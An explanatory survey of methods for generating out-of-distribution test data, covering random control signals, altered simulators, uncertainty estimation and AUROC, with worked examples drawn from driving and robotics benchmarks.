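# Generating out-of-distribution test data with random control signals, simulators and noise-perturbed models

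## What is out-of-distribution test data, and why must it be generated?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data comes from a different process than the one that produced a machine-learning model's training data. Engineers use it to test whether a trained model still behaves acceptably on unusual input, and whether a warning mechanism attached to the model raises an alarm. Recordings of unusual conditions are rare, so engineers often make the data themselves. They can send a system odd commands, alter the simulator it runs in, or add random noise to a trained model's weights (the numbers it learned) so that the model acts differently. Most of this work comes from robotics, simulated driving, software testing and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

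A lane-keeping neural network receives a frame from a car's front camera and returns a steering angle. If it was trained only on laps that a careful human drove in sunshine, more sunny laps cannot show whether its uncertainty rises on input it never learned to handle. Testing that requires snow, darkness, or a car that has already drifted halfway out of its lane, a position that a careful driver never records. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) ran a similar test in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They trained copies of DAVE-2, a small steering network from NVIDIA, on more than 32,000 sunny frames from a driving simulator, with some extra recordings of a car recovering its position. They then measured the copies' uncertainty on recordings of 51 single laps in rain, fog, snow or darkness, to see whether it rose in the three seconds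 before the car left the road.

In-distribution data comes from the same process as the training data, and that process includes the weather, track, camera and driver. Another sunny lap by the same driver is in-distribution even though all its frames are new. So is a rare sunny frame with a bird across the lens. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that outliers in general can lie in a low-density region of the training distribution without any shift.

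Other definitions are in use. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) counts a combination of state and action as OOD if it never appeared in training. With camera images, nearly every new frame would then be OOD. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls the term a misnomer for many applications and instead defines OOD by whether the model's predictions can be relied on. That is convenient for certification, but it makes failure part of the definition, so one can no longer ask how often OOD inputs cause failures.

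### Unfamiliar, abnormal or failure-causing

An input can be unfamiliar to a model, physically abnormal, or likely to make the model fail. These properties often occur together, but each can occur alone.

A rearranged scene is unfamiliar, but nothing is physically wrong with it, and the model may still work. *VLA-Scope* (2026) tested a robot policy, a trained model that chooses the robot's movements based on camera images and a verbal instruction. When the layout changed, the policy failed in 27.5% of 200 rollouts (recorded runs), so the unfamiliar layout did not cause failure in the other 145. When the camera was changed, the policy failed in 77.5% of rollouts.

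A system can be abnormal without its inputs being out of distribution. Suppose a car's steering pulls to the left because of a part that was already bent during every training lap. The car is defective, but the network has learned to compensate, and its inputs look the same as they did in training.

Models can also fail on ordinary input. Grewal and colleagues included deliberately faulty driving models that left the road in sunshine, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that classifiers often misclassify some of their own training examples.

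Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, compared how unfamiliar conditions were with how often a controller failed on cartpole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They trained a small network under one set of physical parameters, then varied gravity, pole length and pole mass, running 100 simulations per setting. A run counted as safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps. The likelihood of the trajectories under the training conditions peaked only at the original parameters and fell sharply for many other settings, but safety often did not fall with it. On average, the controller coped with changes in mass, but it did worse as gravity rose and within one range of pole lengths.

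Whether an alarm is false depends on whether the task is to detect OOD input or to predict failure. If a car completes a snowy lap, an alarm during that lap is correct for the first task but wrong for the second. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) sorted robot rollouts by outcome and by whether the researchers had changed the scene. One existing method, which measures how far an observation lies from clusters of familiar ones, flagged about three quarters of the successful runs as failures. Their method raises an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions also vary widely. It reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone) of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier method they tried.

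Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, concluded that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, prefer separate monitors for conditions outside the designers' specification, input unlike the training data, and input that the specific model handles badly. Separate monitors seem better where failures are too rare to count, because a monitor for unfamiliar input at least identifies cases where nobody has evidence that the model works.

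### What each method of generation changes

The probability of a rollout is a product of simple factors, and the generators differ in which factor they alter. Let $s_t$ be the state at time $t$ (for the car, its position, speed and surroundings) and $a_t$ the action. Then

$$p(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_T)=\rho(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states, $\pi$ is the policy, and $P$ is the dynamics, which give the next state from the current state and action. A lane-keeping network receives a camera frame $o_t$ instead of the state $s_t$, so the product also includes a sensor model $O(o_t\mid s_t)$ at each step, and the policy becomes $\pi(a_t\mid o_t)$.

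| Generator | What it changes | In the lane-keeping case |
|---|---|---|
| Random control signals | Replaces $\pi$ with commands that ignore the state | Steering angles drawn at random |
| Altered simulator | $P$, or the sensor model $O$ | Less tyre grip, or a blurred camera |
| Perturbed policy | Shifts $\pi$ through noise in its weights, by an amount that depends on the state | A car that holds the straights and cuts one bend |
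| Perturbed generative model | The distribution from which the model samples its outputs | Synthetic road scenes with warped lane markings |

Random control does not change the transition probabilities $P$, so every recorded transition follows the system's ordinary physics, even though the car ends up in places a careful driver would avoid. Whether these transitions count as OOD depends on the definition. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that defines an OOD transition by a shift in transition probability. Under that definition, random steering produces no OOD transitions, but altered simulators can. *DEEDEE* (2025) uses the usual names for the two kinds of alteration: "sensory" anomalies corrupt what the agent observes, for instance with noise, and "semantic" anomalies modify the dynamics,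 for instance through wind or gravity.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) stress in *OOD-RL-Bench* that a policy helps to generate its own future inputs, because every action alters the states that follow. A change to one factor therefore affects the rest of the rollout. For example, camera noise doesn't change the physics, but the network steers in response to it, the car drifts, and a few seconds later even a clean camera would show an unfamiliar view. Blurring the frames of a finished recording would not reproduce that drift.

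### Two ways to estimate uncertainty

Many tests use the model's own uncertainty as a stand-in for unfamiliarity, but only epistemic uncertainty is suitable for this. Sedlmeier and colleagues explain how it differs from aleatoric uncertainty with the example of predicting how far cars on a motorway travel in a given time. If the data don't include the cars' speeds, the distances vary in a way that more data of the same kind will never remove, and this uncertainty is aleatoric. If the data do include speed, but every car so far has gone equally fast, the uncertainty about faster cars is epistemic, and recordings of faster cars would reduce it. For the lane-keeping network, a fork where the human driver went left half the time creates aleatoric uncertainty even though the road is familiar, while snow creates epistemic uncertainty.

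A deep ensemble is a set of networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The mean of their outputs is the prediction, and the variance is the uncertainty. Training on sunny frames brings the networks' outputs close together on such frames but does not ensure similar outputs on snowy ones. If five networks return 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1 degrees on a sunny frame, the mean is 2 and the variance 0.4. If they return −10, 4, 15, 0 and 1 on a snowy frame, the mean is still 2, but the variance is 64.4. The method requires several training runs and several computations per frame, and the networks may still give similar outputs on a new input. Mittag and colleagues therefore treat the variance as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and not as a complete anomaly score.

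Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step to prevent overfitting, and engineers normally disable it once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and pass the same input through the network $T$ times. Each pass uses a different random subset of neurons and gives a slightly different output $\hat{y}_t$. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the variance of those outputs:

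$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\approx\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^{\,2}-\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t\Big)^2.$$

The dropout rate must be chosen carefully. Grewal and colleagues discarded networks with rates above 0.40 because those networks could not finish a lap, and got their best results with a rate of 0.05 and 32 passes.

Ensembles performed best in both groups' comparisons. Grewal and colleagues scored each method by F3, a percentage that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right, giving more weight to failures caught. Their best ensembles scored 90 to 94, and dropout scored 73 to 76. Sedlmeier and colleagues moved the start and goal positions in a small grid maze steadily further from those used in training. Ensembles whose members shared most of their layers scored between 0.674 and 0.958 on F1, which weights the two shares equally, and did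 better as the change grew. A variant of dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738, and its uncertainty fell between two of the settings even though the agent performed worse. All of these networks, from 2020 and 2024, were small, and the margin may not carry over to larger ones.

Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that uncertainty about which label fits differs from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A classifier that has learned to separate cats from dogs may label an aeroplane with great confidence because the aeroplane happens to share the features that distinguish one animal from the other. They argue that ensembles do not remove this difference between the two kinds of uncertainty.

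### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector turns an uncertainty estimate, or some other measurement, into a score for each input. A higher score means the input is more likely to be OOD, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a detector gives four sunny frames the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four snowy frames the scores 4, 5, 7 and 8. With a threshold of 4.5, three of the four snowy frames trigger an alarm, a true-positive rate of 75%, and so does one of the four sunny frames, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 6.5 removes the false alarm, but the detector then misses a second snowy frame.

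AUROC summarises the scores without using a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD case scores higher than a random in-distribution case, with ties counting half. The eight frames make 16 pairs of one snowy and one sunny frame, and the snowy frame scores higher in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes.

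A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. At 20 frames a second, a false-positive rate of 1% means a false alarm every five seconds on average. The engineer must also set the threshold before any OOD data arrives. Grewal and colleagues fitted a curve to the uncertainty scores from clean sunny laps and chose a threshold that only a small, preselected fraction of such scores would exceed. Sedlmeier and colleagues used the mean training uncertainty plus one standard deviation, which would flag about 16% of familiar inputs if the scores followed a bell curve.

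The figure also depends on what the tester counts as a positive. In *VLA-Scope*, the AUROC for telling OOD from familiar input was 0.945. A separate predictor of which OOD rollouts would fail had an AUROC of 0.685 after ten actions and 0.850 after sixty.

### Why collected data runs out

Some OOD data appears only after a system has been deployed. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, list mechanical wear, weather and the behaviour of others among the things that change after deployment, and point out that designers cannot anticipate every such change. Other data is too dangerous to collect. A robot made to fail on purpose can damage itself and its surroundings, which is why Römer and colleagues built a method that needs no examples of failure. In reinforcement learning, even simulated OOD data was once hard to obtain. Sedlmeier and colleagues found no public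 environments in 2020 that allowed systematic modification, so they made two. Researchers have since published several benchmarks, including OOD-RL-Bench, which has nine procedures, called anomaly injectors, that each introduce a chosen fault into a rollout.

Collecting or generating more data cannot cover every out-of-distribution case, because the term includes every data-generating process except the one that produced the training data. Just ten features of a road scene, with five settings each, give 9,765,625 combinations. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) concludes that, for models that must keep working under a shift, researchers have to make assumptions about the kinds and degrees of shift.

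Detectors face the same limit. In *Are All Outliers Alike?* (2021), Kaur, Jha and colleagues placed three clusters of OOD points around a toy data set of two classes and set each detector to accept 95% of the familiar points. A detector that measured distance from the training data as a whole caught 39% of the OOD points and missed the two clusters that lay near or between the classes. One based on the classifier's confidence caught 61% and missed the cluster furthest away. A combination of four detectors caught 99.6%, but the test included only the clusters that the experimenters had thought of. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that the internal features of image classifiers that best exposed one OOD collection made a distance-based detector worse on two others. A high AUROC on simulated snow is therefore evidence about snow of that kind and severity, and separate experiments are needed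 to test whether it predicts anything about unexpected real inputs.

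## How do random control signals take a model outside its training data?

Random control replaces the usual driver or controller with commands that ignore the state of the system. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and a command, so it receives the random commands directly as input. A lane-keeping network only outputs commands, so random steering affects its input indirectly, by moving the car into unusual positions. The engineer then gives the network camera frames from those positions or lets it take over the steering there.

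### The signals

Most of the signals come from system identification, the branch of engineering that fits models of dynamics to measurements. The *neuromancer.psl.signals* module, part of a Python library from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), generates nearly all of them.

Independent noise takes a new random value at every time step, so a car that takes 20 commands a second gets 20 unrelated steering angles a second. A random step signal holds each value for a while before jumping to another. Autocorrelated noise keeps a fraction $\phi$ of its last value and adds a new random amount, $u_{t+1}=\phi u_t+e_t$. Setting $\phi=0$ gives independent noise, and a $\phi$ near 1 gives a slow drift. A pseudo-random binary sequence jumps between two values, such as full left and full right, at times that look random but that a computer can reproduce exactly. A sum of sinusoids, or multisine,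 adds waves of chosen frequencies, usually with random phases. A frequency sweep is a single wave whose frequency rises or falls steadily. PNNL's module has no sweep, but the textbook *Mastering System Identification in 100 Exercises* includes one.

### Why independent noise reaches few new states

Independent commands tend to cancel before they move the system far. A one-variable system shows by how much:

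$$x_{t+1}=a x_t+b u_t,\qquad |a|<1.$$

Here $x$ could be a car's speed above or below its normal speed, and $u$ the extra throttle. The system keeps a fraction $a$ of its deviation at each step. Let $u$ have mean zero, variance $s^2$ and autocorrelation $\phi$, and let the system run until the variance $V$ of $x$ and the covariance $c$ between $x_t$ and $u_t$ stop changing. The fresh part of $u_{t+1}$ is unrelated to anything earlier, so

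$$c=E[x_{t+1}u_{t+1}]=\phi\,E[x_{t+1}u_t]=\phi\,(a c+b s^2),\qquad\text{hence}\qquad c=\frac{\phi b s^2}{1-a\phi}.$$

Squaring the system equation and averaging gives $V=a^2V+b^2s^2+2ab\,c$. Substituting $c$ and solving for $V$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(x)=\frac{b^2s^2(1+a\phi)}{(1-a^2)(1-a\phi)}.$$

With $a=0.95$ and $b=s=1$, the standard deviation of $x$ is about 3.2 for independent noise and 14.1 for autocorrelated noise with $\phi=0.95$, although the commands are equally strong. Suppose the training data covered every $x$ between −10 and 10. If the noise is Gaussian, $x$ is outside that range in about 0.2% of steps with the independent signal and about 48% with the autocorrelated one.

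The same system responds to the other signals as follows, with each command signal scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

| Command signal | Standard deviation of $x$ |
|---|---|
| Independent noise | 3.2 |
| Random values held for 20 steps | 12.2 |
| Autocorrelated noise, $\phi=0.95$ | 14.1 |
| Binary signal, 90% chance of switching at each step | 1.2 |
| Binary signal, 2.5% chance of switching at each step | 14.1 |
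| Sine wave with a period of 20 steps | 3.2 |
| Sine wave with a period of 200 steps | 17.1 |
| Equal mix of those two sine waves | 12.3 |
| Slow sweep from a period of 200 steps down to 2 | Falls from 17.1 to 0.5 |

The binary generator in PNNL's module has a documented default of a 90% chance of switching. On a system that responds as slowly as this one, that setting would explore less than independent noise does.

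Slow signals produce few cases of a high state with a strongly negative command, such as hard braking at top speed. With $\phi=0.95$, the correlation between $x$ and $u$ is about 0.69, because a high state is usually the result of high commands that are still going on. Independent noise covers combinations of state and command evenly, but only for states near the centre. A test that needs both extreme states and varied commands can add fast noise to a slow signal.

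Some states, such as a car's sideways position on a flat road, have nothing to pull them back. For these states $a=1$, and the spread keeps growing throughout the run. Independent noise then reaches new states, but over a long run, noise with $\phi=0.95$ spreads the state about six times as far in the same number of steps.

### Amplitude, bandwidth, duration and actuator limits

In this equation, doubling the amplitude of the commands doubles the spread of $x$. Bandwidth, the range of frequencies that holds most of a signal's power, matters as much. At equal amplitude, the sine wave with a period of 200 steps moves the system five times as far as the one with a period of 20. Fast components are still useful for testing how a model predicts rapid reversals or vibration.

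A short rollout limits how far a slow signal can move the state. Starting from rest, a constant command of 1 brings $x$ to 12.8 after 20 steps and 19.1 after 60, approaching a limit of 20. A ten-step rollout would end before reaching those states.

Long rollouts are harder to score if a dynamics model has to run on its own predictions. *A guided residual search for nonlinear state-space identification* (Floren and Swevers, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, if each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L>1$, the error after $n$ steps can reach $\varepsilon(L^n-1)/(L-1)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $L=1.1$, that is 11.6 after 50 steps. A large error late in a run may therefore come from accumulated error rather than unfamiliar commands. Restarting the model from the recorded state every few steps separates the two causes.

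Actuators, the motors and valves that carry out commands, have limits on both size and speed. PNNL's generators accept minimum and maximum values, and some also accept a maximum step size. A signal's crest factor is its peak divided by its root-mean-square (RMS) value, so under a fixed limit on the peak, a lower crest factor allows a higher RMS value. The crest factor is 1 for a binary signal that switches between equal positive and negative values, 1.4 for a single sine wave, and 6.3 for the sum of 20 equal sine waves whose peaks coincide. If the steering stops at 30 degrees, the binary signal has an RMS angle of 30 degrees, and the sum of 20 sine waves has one of less than 5. Giving the sine waves random phases usually lowers the peak, and the textbook has exercises on that method and on optimising the phases directly.

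### Silverbox: the same circuit, driven harder

The Silverbox benchmark isolates the effect of amplitude unusually well. *Three free data sets for development and benchmarking in nonlinear system identification* (Wigren and Schoukens, 2013) describes the data, which come from an electronic circuit that imitates a weight on a spring with friction. The spring's force includes a cubic term that makes it stiffen as it stretches, so the circuit behaves differently at large amplitudes even though its physics never changes.

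The training input is a set of multisines at constant amplitude. The main test input is random noise whose amplitude grows steadily, so its plot looks like an arrowhead. Beintema, Tóth and Schoukens confirm in *Nonlinear state-space identification using deep encoder networks* (2020) that the training amplitude is below the highest test amplitude. According to *Structured state-space models are deep Wiener models* (2023), the first 25,000 of about 40,500 test steps stay within the range of the training data. *Deep Convolutional Networks in System Identification* (2019) similarly places the part outside that range in the last third of the test.

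Champneys, Beintema and colleagues (2024), in *Baseline Results for Selected Nonlinear System Identification Benchmarks*, ran ten standard models on this signal, and all ten had a larger error on the full arrowhead than on the part within the training range. For a gated recurrent unit, a neural network with a memory, the error rose from 0.947 to 2.80 millivolts. The second figure also includes the steps within the training range. If the last 38% of steps lie beyond that range, the error on those steps was about 4.4 millivolts. Some of the increase is due to scale, since larger signals allow larger errors, and a linear model's error also more than doubled, from 6.58 to 14.4 millivolts.

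Changing the input from multisines to noise did little by itself to increase the recurrent network's error, which was 1.49 millivolts on held-out multisines and lower on noise of moderate amplitude. All of the arrowhead is OOD in the sense that a different process produced the input, but only the high-amplitude part caused large errors. Labelling all of it OOD would therefore lower a detector's AUROC when the detector gives low scores to data that the model handles well.

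A model's assumptions about the physics can matter more than its accuracy within the training range. Floren and Swevers combined a linear model with a small neural network, which had an error of 0.31 millivolts within the training range and 1.13 millivolts on the full signal. An older model built from polynomials up to the third degree had an error of only 0.26 millivolts on the full signal. Floren and Swevers attribute this lower error to the match between the model's cubic terms and the circuit's cubic spring, but engineers seldom know the right form so exactly. In a second experiment, they trained on vibrations of an F-16 aircraft at 73.6 newtons RMS and tested at 85.7. Their network-based model had relative errors of 9% to 13% on the three sensors, compared with 12% to 21% for a linear model. This suggests that a flexible model can keep its advantage when the amplitude rises by only 16%.

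### Recorded commands and hidden disturbances

Random commands do not change the dynamics, but the log shows this only if it includes the commands that the system actually received. A disturbance missing from the log looks like a change in the dynamics. Suppose the system above is at $x=10$ and the logged command is 1, so the next state should be $0.95\times10+1=10.5$. If an actuator fault subtracts 3 from the command and this is not logged, the next state is 7.5, which is 3 below the value that the known dynamics give for the logged command. If the engineer had deliberately sent a command of −2 instead, the next state would also be 7.5, but the logged transition would match the dynamics exactly. A detector of changed dynamics should raise an alarm only in the first case, even though the system moved in the same way in both.

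Wind affects a log in the same way as the hidden fault, and an actuator limit can too. If a program records a command of 3 but the motor cuts it to 1, the recorded command is 2 higher than the one applied. An engineer who wants the log to show unusual control rather than an apparent fault should record the command after any such limit, or measure what the actuator did.

*A Real-Robot Dataset for Assessing Transferability of Learned Dynamics Models* (Agudelo-España, Zadaianchuk et al., 2020) describes a dataset made by sending random torques (turning forces) to a robot arm with three joints. A safety program overrode the commands whenever the arm was about to hit itself or reach the end of a joint's travel. If the dataset contained only the commands, each override would look like a brief change in the arm's physics. It therefore also contains the measured torques, which the researchers used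 to drive a simulated copy of the arm.

Detectors can make the opposite mistake and treat a healthy response to an unfamiliar command as a fault. Yadav, Malhotra and colleagues (2016), in *ODE-Augmented Training Improves Anomaly Detection in Sensor Data from Machines*, worked on this problem with a vehicle engine. They modelled the coolant temperature $C$ as a response to the accelerator pedal position $A$:

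$$\frac{dC}{dt}=p_0A-p_1C+p_2.$$

Apart from the constant $p_2$, this is the continuous-time version of the system above, so quick pedal movements hardly change the temperature, but a long press does. Drivers mostly held the pedal in a high or a low position. The researchers tallied how long each position lasted and how far down the pedal was, drew new pedal sequences from those tallies, and solved the equation for each sequence. They took the constants $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ from the recorded run with the most similar pedal movements.

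They used the generated data to train a fault detector, not to test it. The detector was a recurrent network that predicted upcoming sensor readings and raised an alarm when its errors became improbable. To test it, they inserted faults into recordings of a normal engine, including coolant readings that behaved as if the pedal were up when it was down. Adding 125 generated series to 40 real ones raised the F1 score from 0.49 to 0.64. The share of alarms that were right rose from 0.34 to 0.52, while the share of faults caught fell from 0.85 to 0.83, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. With 322 real series, adding generated ones raised F1 from 0.55 to 0.67. Training on generated series alone gave an F1 of only 0.46.

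The same procedure could test for false alarms by simulating a healthy engine under new pedal movements, which a good detector would not flag. The test would be mild, because the pedal positions and durations come from the recordings and mainly their combinations are new. Any error in the fitted equation would also appear in the data as if it were normal engine behaviour.

### When expert control is the unfamiliar case

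Random control signals are OOD only for a model trained on other kinds of control. For a dynamics model trained on random steering, more random steering is in-distribution. A skilled driver's steering may be OOD for that model, because a skilled driver can hold a car steady at high speed for a minute, which random steering almost never does.

Some methods assume that a robot's actions are always in-distribution. In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) predicted collisions from unfamiliar camera images, but made this assumption about actions because the robot's own controller chooses them. That is reasonable while the controller stays the same, but engineers often learn a dynamics model in order to design a new controller.

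Agudelo-España and colleagues built their dataset to measure what happens after such a change. They recorded 50 rollouts from each of eight families of controllers, with each rollout lasting 14 seconds at 1,000 commands a second. Four families sent smooth random torques that did not depend on the arm's position. These families differed in how strong the torques were and how quickly they varied, with correlation lasting from about 16 to 255 milliseconds. The other four families tracked a random target made of three sine waves per joint, using commands that responded to the arm's position. The target frequencies were either below 3.75 hertz or between 3.75 and 7.5, and the arm moved either on its left side only or through its full safe range. The researchers used 38 of each family's rollouts for training, 3 for choosing settings and 9 for testing.

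The published comparison used only the sine-wave families. The researchers trained every method on slow movements on the left side, then tested them on nine new rollouts of that kind and nine from each of the other three families. The methods included neural networks, Gaussian processes (a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty), linear models and the physical equations of a rigid arm. Each method predicted the arm's state from one thousandth of a second to one second ahead, except the physical equations, which predicted at most a tenth of a second ahead.

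Errors were always substantially higher under the new controllers, and the ranking of the methods changed. Neural networks ranked best on the ordinary test, while a linear model that used the last ten measurements ranked best on the unfamiliar movements. Gaussian processes also tended to rank worse on those movements. The physical equations were perfect on the simulated arm but very poor on the real one, so an engineer who compared the methods only in simulation would have chosen the wrong one. The equations probably did poorly on the real arm because they left out the behaviour of the motors.

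Ordinary test error can therefore mislead, but it doesn't always. On Silverbox, the ten models that Champneys and colleagues tested ranked in nearly the same order within the training range and on the full signal, with the linear models near the bottom both times. The robot result is a ranking averaged over several tasks on one arm, which also moved more aggressively in the unfamiliar tests. This is good evidence that a model needs to be tested under the controller it will be used with, but only weak evidence that simple models extrapolate better.

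### Familiar positions, unfamiliar commands

Random commands can fall outside the training data even when that data includes runs by a random controller. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated vehicle that moved at a constant speed and steered around a round obstacle. They trained DreamerV3, a world model that compresses images into vectors and predicts the next vector, on runs by expert and random controllers. They left out every run that ended in a collision. The data therefore contained many positions close to the obstacle but hardly any variety in the commands given there, because most other commands would have led to a crash.

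The trained model responded too weakly to steering in those places. In the simulator, a given change in the steering command turned the vehicle by the same amount everywhere. Near the obstacle, the model predicted nearly the same next vector for different commands, and it underestimated the turn more as the command moved further from those in the data.

Because the model responded too weakly to unfamiliar commands, detectors that examined its predictions had difficulty detecting them. Suppose that changing the command by 0.5 moves the true next vector by 0.5 but the predicted one by only 0.1. If the original prediction was accurate, the new one is wrong by at least 0.4, yet it has moved so little that it may still lie within the detector's familiar region. Yu and colleagues proved a general form of this argument and tested it by altering the commands by increasing amounts at recorded positions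 near the obstacle. The average score of a detector that measured distance to familiar predictions stayed below its alarm threshold over the whole range. Ensemble disagreement rose on average, but in some cases it fell as the command became stranger, because all the members had learned the same weak response. A third detector, based on a generative method called flow matching, reacted most strongly but still accepted some dangerous commands.

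A test with random commands should therefore vary the command at many kinds of positions, including those close to failure, and compare the model's prediction with what the system did. Averaging the prediction errors over open road would hide the problem, and so would relying on the detector's score alone.

To fix this, Yu and colleagues penalized the model during training for responding weakly to commands, but only where it had plenty of data. They then let a random controller drive and used each detector to replace the commands it rejected. Over 200 runs, adding the penalty raised the share without a collision from 60% to 80% with the distance detector, from 91% to 96% with flow matching and from 38% to 44% with the ensemble. They also tested a four-legged robot, using 60 minutes of collision-free driving by a person as training data. Over 50 runs, the share rose from 24% to 38% with the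 distance detector, from 90% to 100% with flow matching and from 15% to 75% with the ensemble.

The penalty rewards a strong response, whether or not it is correct. In a separate task where a robot arm pulled a block out of a stack, a moderate setting cut failures from 11.8% to 4.7%, but the strongest setting raised them to 12.8%. Safe runs also measure detection only indirectly, because a filter can prevent collisions by rejecting harmless commands along with dangerous ones. On the four-legged robot, the improved ensemble filter overrode 59% of the random controller's commands.

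## How are simulators altered to produce faults and unfamiliar dynamics?

An engineer can leave the policy in control and change the simulator's physics, the sensor readings or the effect of the commands, instead of replacing the policy with random commands. The engineer decides when the change begins, so every time step has a known label.

Most benchmarks follow the same procedure. The engineer runs the policy in the normal simulator, fits a detector to these clean rollouts, and then chooses a fault, its severity and its onset, the time step at which it begins. The engineer then either reruns the policy with the fault in the simulator or edits the recording of a clean run. Steps before the onset count as in-distribution and later ones as OOD. The engineer should also keep a clean rollout with the same random seed as the faulty one, which fixes the simulator's random choices, so that the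 two runs are identical up to the onset.

### Editing a recording or changing the live run

Suppose a policy steers a car back by half its distance $y$ from the lane centre at each step. The car is driving along the centre when a steering fault starts to push it 0.2 metres to the right per step:

$$y_{t+1}=y_t+u_t+0.2,\qquad u_t=-0.5\,y_t.$$

In a live run, the policy steers against the push, and the car settles 0.4 metres right of the centre, where its corrections cancel the fault. If the engineer edited a clean recording by adding 0.2 metres per step to the positions, the car would be two metres off after ten steps, but the log would contain no correction. Changing only the logged commands would also be wrong, because the car would seem to steer right and stay in the centre. A detector could catch both edited runs and still miss the real fault, since an offset of 0.4 metres may be well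 within the training range.

Changing gravity in a simulator can produce behaviour that no clean recording contains. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) raised gravity by 50% after 500 time steps in a simulation of a two-legged walker. The walker dropped to its knees, then repeatedly tried to get up and fell again.

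Sensor faults also change behaviour if the policy receives the faulty readings. Danesh and Fern corrupt the readings before the policy gets them, so a broken sensor can send the robot off course. Mittag and colleagues add sensor faults to the stored recording, after the policy has acted on the correct readings. Their edited runs represent a fault in the detector's copy of the data rather than in a sensor the policy depends on. The advantage of editing is that clean and faulty rollouts differ only by the fault, so any difference in a detector's scores must come from it.

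### The common faults

In the table, $s_t$ is the true state, $o_t$ the reading that replaces it and $a_t$ the policy's command.

| Fault | What the engineer changes |
|---|---|
| Physical parameter | Gravity, mass, length or engine power takes a new value |
| Sensor noise | $o_t=s_t+e_t$, with $e_t$ random |
| Calibration failure | $o_t=c\,s_t$ for some sensors |
| Sensor shutdown | $o_t=0$ for some sensors |
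| Sensor drift | $o_t=s_t+e_t$, with $e_t$ growing over time |
| Delay | $o_t=s_{t-k}$, a reading from $k$ steps earlier |
| Altered action | The system receives $c\,a_t$, $a_t+b$, $a_t$ plus noise, or one command over and over |
| Wind or a push | An extra force on the body, or a change to the commands that imitates one |

Two benchmarks can use the same name for different faults. Danesh and Fern simulate wind by altering the policy's commands, without applying a force. If the policy chooses between left and right, they cancel some of its commands in one direction and strengthen those in the other. If commands are continuous, they add a constant. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, apply a force directly to one part of the robot, such as the forearm of a robot arm. They also count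 altered actions as changed dynamics, which makes sense if the log contains only the intended commands.

### How severe should a fault be?

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made very large changes to the simulated physics. On cartpole they varied gravity, the mass of the cart, the length and mass of the pole, and the force of each push, one at a time, from a tenth to ten times the normal value. On a second task, a motor-driven pendulum, they went from a twentieth to twenty times the normal value. They also corrupted the images of the video game Pong with noise, blur and pixelation. Each change lasted for the whole episode, and they tested detection only on versions where the trained agent failed.

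The detectors used the agent's uncertainty, estimated with an ensemble, with dropout, or with DropConnect, a variant of dropout that switches off random weights instead of neurons. The headline results are the best of five trials. With a pole four times its normal length, the ensemble's best AUROC was 0.993 and its mean was 0.883. With gravity at eight times its normal value, DropConnect's AUROC ranged from 0.693 to 0.992. On the pendulum, the best AUROC from any method was 0.727, with gravity at five times its normal value. An agent's uncertainty may therefore rise only a little even when the physics changes greatly.

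Danesh and Fern wanted faults that the policy could survive for a while, because a crash is easy to detect and an alarm is most useful before the crash. They started each fault at a random moment, changed gravity by no more than about 12%, and corrupted at most a fifth of the sensors. Their benchmark covers seven simulators, including cartpole, a lunar lander and four simulated walking or running robots. Each simulator has eight faults: four in the sensors, two directions of wind, changed gravity, and changed body parts or motor power. There are 1,000 faulty rollouts for each combination of simulator and fault, and 10,000 clean rollouts for each simulator.

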